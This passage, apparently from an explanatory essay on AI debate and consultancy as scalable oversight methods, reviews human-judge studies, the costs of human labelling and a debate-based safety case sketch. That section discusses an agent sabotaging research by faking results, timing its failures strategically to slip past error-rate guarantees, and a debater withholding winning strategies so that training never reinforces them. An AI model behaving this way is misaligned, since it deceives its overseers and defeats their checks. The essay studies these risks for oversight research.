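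The debate then catches 76% of the faulty guides (0.80 × 0.95). If 20 guides in 100 have a serious fault, full reviews take 200 hours and miss two of them, while debates take about 17 hours and miss about five. The theorems about the contract with 1,000 clauses avoid this problem because they assume that Bob always finds the bad clause. Here he would have to find about 95% of the faults to match a full review. Adding a second opponent would also match it, at twice the checking time, but only if that opponent missed faults independently of Bob. Two copies of the same model would probably miss the same faults.

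The company should probably do the full two-hour review before sending people into the mountains with a guide. For training labels, though, debates look like a much better use of human time. Suppose each method also wrongly rejects 5% of the sound guides, since Bob always objects to something. Full reviews then judge 94% of all guides correctly and debates about 91%. If the mistakes were random, the company would need about an eighth more verdicts from debates than from full reviews to get the same information, but collecting them would take about a tenth of the human time.

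But Bob will probably miss the same kinds of faults repeatedly. If he never notices a dried-up spring, every guide that relies on one passes, and the assistant learns that water doesn't matter. A person reading the whole guide would catch most of these faults. Debate would therefore save time on the faults Bob can see, but the company would still need full reviews to teach the assistant about the others.

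### When the assistant chooses its own answer

The company could also use open consultancy, in which a person sees the assistant's answer and its reasons and decides whether to accept the answer. In most experiments with human judges, researchers instead assigned the consultant a side, so it argued for the wrong answer half the time.

The difference matters because people tend to believe the consultant. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. Together these give the 60% for consultancy, compared with 70% for debate. If judges had responded the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would have matched the debate result. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would have reached 79%. These estimates are rough because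 a consultant that chooses its own answer will tend to be wrong on the claims that are also hardest for people.

*Confirmation bias* describes two studies from 2025 that used open consultancy as the baseline. In the first, 192 people recruited through the site Prolific each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI system was usually but not always right, and it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants guessed alone, then questioned the system and answered again. Before this conversation, half of them read two arguments that the system had written, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate. The researchers also told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus, which made no significant difference. The median time was about seven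 minutes per question.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The system alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better to accept its answer every time. Those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time after the conversation, compared with 69% for the others. The planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments, but with 384 answers in each group, the results are compatible with effects from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about ten.

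The arguments did seem to help on the questions that the system got wrong, where people who had read both sides were more accurate (p < .001). However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and in 20 of the 72 conversations where a participant was right and the system's first answer was wrong, the system switched to arguing for the right answer. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges in 2024, but in their experiments debate also made judges less accurate when the system was right.

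For training, a judge's ability to catch the system's mistakes can matter more than the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose an assistant answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. One judge accepts every answer, while another accepts 65 of the 75 right answers and rejects 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Both judges are right 75% of the time. The first rewards right and wrong answers equally, so the assistant learns nothing. The second rewards 87% of right answers but only 60% of wrong ones, so training favors right answers. Debate could therefore make labels more useful without raising their overall accuracy.

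### Better questions

The second study in *Confirmation bias* tested whether an AI system could help people by suggesting what to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

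Participants who had the list of GPT-4's suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Another ten people, who searched the internet without any AI help, were also right 73% of the time. So neither GPT-4's answers nor its suggestions made people noticeably more accurate than searching on their own. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better ones might have helped.

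After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the 39 people who could earn $15 for each correct answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The participants' scores stayed close to GPT-4's 75%, whereas the ten people without AI help scored between 50% and 90%. Two of those ten did better than all 106 others. Ten people is a small group, but a company with a limited budget might save more by finding judges like those two than by any change of protocol.

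The freelancers in the study made 5,088 careful direct judgements at $17.50 each, or about $89,000 before bonuses. Christiano and colleagues had paid about $36 for 5,000 comparisons of Atari clips. So a protocol that halved the time would save a lot of money, even on questions that people can research for themselves.

Neither study tested a full debate, because neither included a second system assigned to expose the first one's mistakes. An opponent with an incentive to find mistakes might choose better points to check than GPT-4 did when asked to help people check its own answer.

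### Whether anything has beaten open consultancy

The two studies' researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy, and nothing published since seems to have changed that. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used many more human judges than most debate experiments and a much stronger model than GPT-4, but its researchers assigned the consultant's side, so it did not test open consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with open consultancy, but all its judges were AI models.

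In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which also used AI judges, a protocol in which two AI systems cooperate to resolve their disagreement did better than debate in 10 of 12 conditions. A second AI system might therefore be more useful as a partner than as an opponent, even if debate did beat open consultancy with human judges. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using protocols of this kind in production.

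The missing human test would take roughly 250 hours of judging, about a quarter of the time that judges spent in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80% requires about 1,100 judgements in each of two groups, at seven minutes per judgement.

### When a single mistake is tolerable

Debate may be useful even if it leaves some mistakes, provided no single one does much harm. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might make a safety case, an argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe to use, for a system trained by debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, then the developers reset the data centre. The main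 danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

The argument goes like this:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game nearly as well as possible.
2. At that level of play honesty wins, so the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
3. Training continues while the system is in use. A debate evaluates every answer and action, and the developers retrain the system after every k decisions. This keeps the share of mistakes small as new kinds of question come up.
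4. In this setting, the remaining mistakes cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost. The company can then lose at most ρk before the next retraining. Over T decisions, the total loss is at most some constant multiple of

ρk√T + ρεT.

Suppose the travel company's assistant answers questions about visas. A wrong answer costs at most $200, and the company retrains the assistant after every 500 answers, so it can lose at most $100,000 in between. The first part of the formula only doubles when the number of answers quadruples, so the amount it adds to the average cost per answer shrinks towards zero. The amount the second part adds doesn't shrink. If 1% of answers remain wrong, they cost up to $2 per answer on average, however long training continues. A travel company can budget for that, but the same error rate would not be acceptable where one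 wrong answer could kill someone.

An average also gives little protection if the system can choose when to fail. The Alignment Team at UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, while a sufficiently advanced system might control them strategically. An error rate of 1% allows an agent 100 bad actions in 10,000, which doesn't prevent sabotage if 20 well-placed ones are enough to fake a result. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every mistake is as harmful as possible. They require evidence that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can get away with, and would use the agent's finished paper only if it passed several separate debates.

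Continued training also requires continued human labelling. People cannot judge a debate about every answer, so the sketch relies on a simulated human judge. The developers need evidence that people judge the final questions without much systematic error, and that the simulation matches their judgement. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts, but they do not estimate how many judgements it would take.

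Suppose the travel company checks its judge model by having people judge 300 debates a week, at ten minutes each. This takes 50 hours a week and produces 15,600 verdicts a year, nearly eight times the 2,000 that the company started with. The total depends on how long the assistant stays in use and how quickly its questions change, but not much on how many answers it gives, so a company with a million customers might need no more checks than one with a thousand. The travel company would need similar checks if it trained continuously on direct judgements. Debate would reduce the time people spend on checks only if each check were shorter or the judge model stayed accurate for longer.

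The sketch is also limited to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. It excludes questions that involve value judgements, so it doesn't cover most uses of goal data. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. One gap is that a debater might avoid trying a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it, and more human labels would not solve this problem.

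### When experts dispute the final question

The debate about the trekking guide ended with something a person could look up on a map. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote, is about tasks where a debate may have no such end point. It calls a task fuzzy if there are no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree. People can easily judge some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgement is systematically flawed on others.

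One example is estimating the probability that a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims. A debate might reduce this to whether an earlier experiment on a different model is relevant to the new one. Experts may still disagree about that, and if the judge gets it wrong, any assessment that relies on the experiment could be wrong too. Dividing the task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in this kind of research.

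Discussion among the judges may not resolve these disagreements. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The questions were factual, with known answers, so discussion might do more for questions that call for expertise. It would take more human time either way.

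Some faults in an argument are not in any single part of it. Suppose Alice recommends a hotel because of ten favourable reviews, each with a 10% chance of being misleading. If the reviews are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If all ten reviewers went on the same free press trip, it could be close to 10%, and reading one review would not reveal this. Bob could object that the reviews have a common source, but the judge would then have to decide how much that matters. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that existing protocols do not handle this kind of evidence satisfactorily.

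Buhl and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a debater defines the same term differently in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only the last step cannot notice the change, though someone who reads the whole document might. Prover-estimator debate has this problem, but cross-examination avoids it because the opponent can point out the inconsistency.

What people want is often hard to define but easy to judge. A customer may be unable to say what makes a good holiday and still know at once which of two she would prefer. Direct judgements work well in such cases, so debate would save little human feedback. It could save more on tasks like the trekking guide, which take a long time to judge as a whole but have parts that a person can check quickly.

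### What developers can test now

Whether debate saves human time on a task depends on four conditions. A developer can at least partly test each one while people can still check the answers.

| Condition | Test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People judge the final questions reliably | Give judges disputed passages that experts have already settled | Questions that the experts also get wrong |
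| The opponent finds the faults | Hide known faults in documents and count how many it names | Faults that nobody thinks to hide |
| A judge model learns from few verdicts | Train it on different numbers of verdicts and compare its accuracy on new debates | Arguments that later debaters will invent |
| The debate repays its reading time | Time people with and without it, and compare their accuracy | Little, on tasks that people can already judge |

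For the first condition, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests using tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert cannot. The developer can then measure how close non-experts come to the expert's verdict when a debate helps them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes two error rates that such a test should measure separately. A check can pass a false claim even when the person carries it out correctly, for example because the map is out of date, or the person can make a mistake, such as misreading the map. Training the judges helps with misreading, but the company has to replace an outdated map.

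Testing the opponent with hidden faults takes less human time than testing it with natural ones. If Bob finds about 80% of them, 62 hidden faults are enough to measure his success rate to within ten percentage points. To collect 62 natural faults, the travel company would have to review about 310 guides in full, which would take 620 hours. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes a similar exercise in which one team uses an AI agent to hide errors in research papers and another team tries to catch them with AI help.

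However, the results of this test can go out of date. Training teaches the assistant to avoid the faults Bob catches, so the remaining faults are increasingly ones he misses. His success rate on the assistant's real mistakes could fall even if he became no worse at finding the hidden ones. The company would still have to review some guides in full from time to time, and these reviews count towards the human work that debate requires.

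Testing the judge model takes several training runs, and developers would have to repeat the test as the debaters found new arguments. Measuring reading time is easier because developers only need to time two groups of judges, as long as they include the time spent on objections that turn out to be wrong.

UK AISI warns that tasks people can oversee easily may also be unusually easy for methods like debate, so good results on them could hide failures on harder tasks. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use debate on systems people can no longer check. It matters less to a developer whose system people can already supervise, because the developer can test debate on the same tasks the system will perform.
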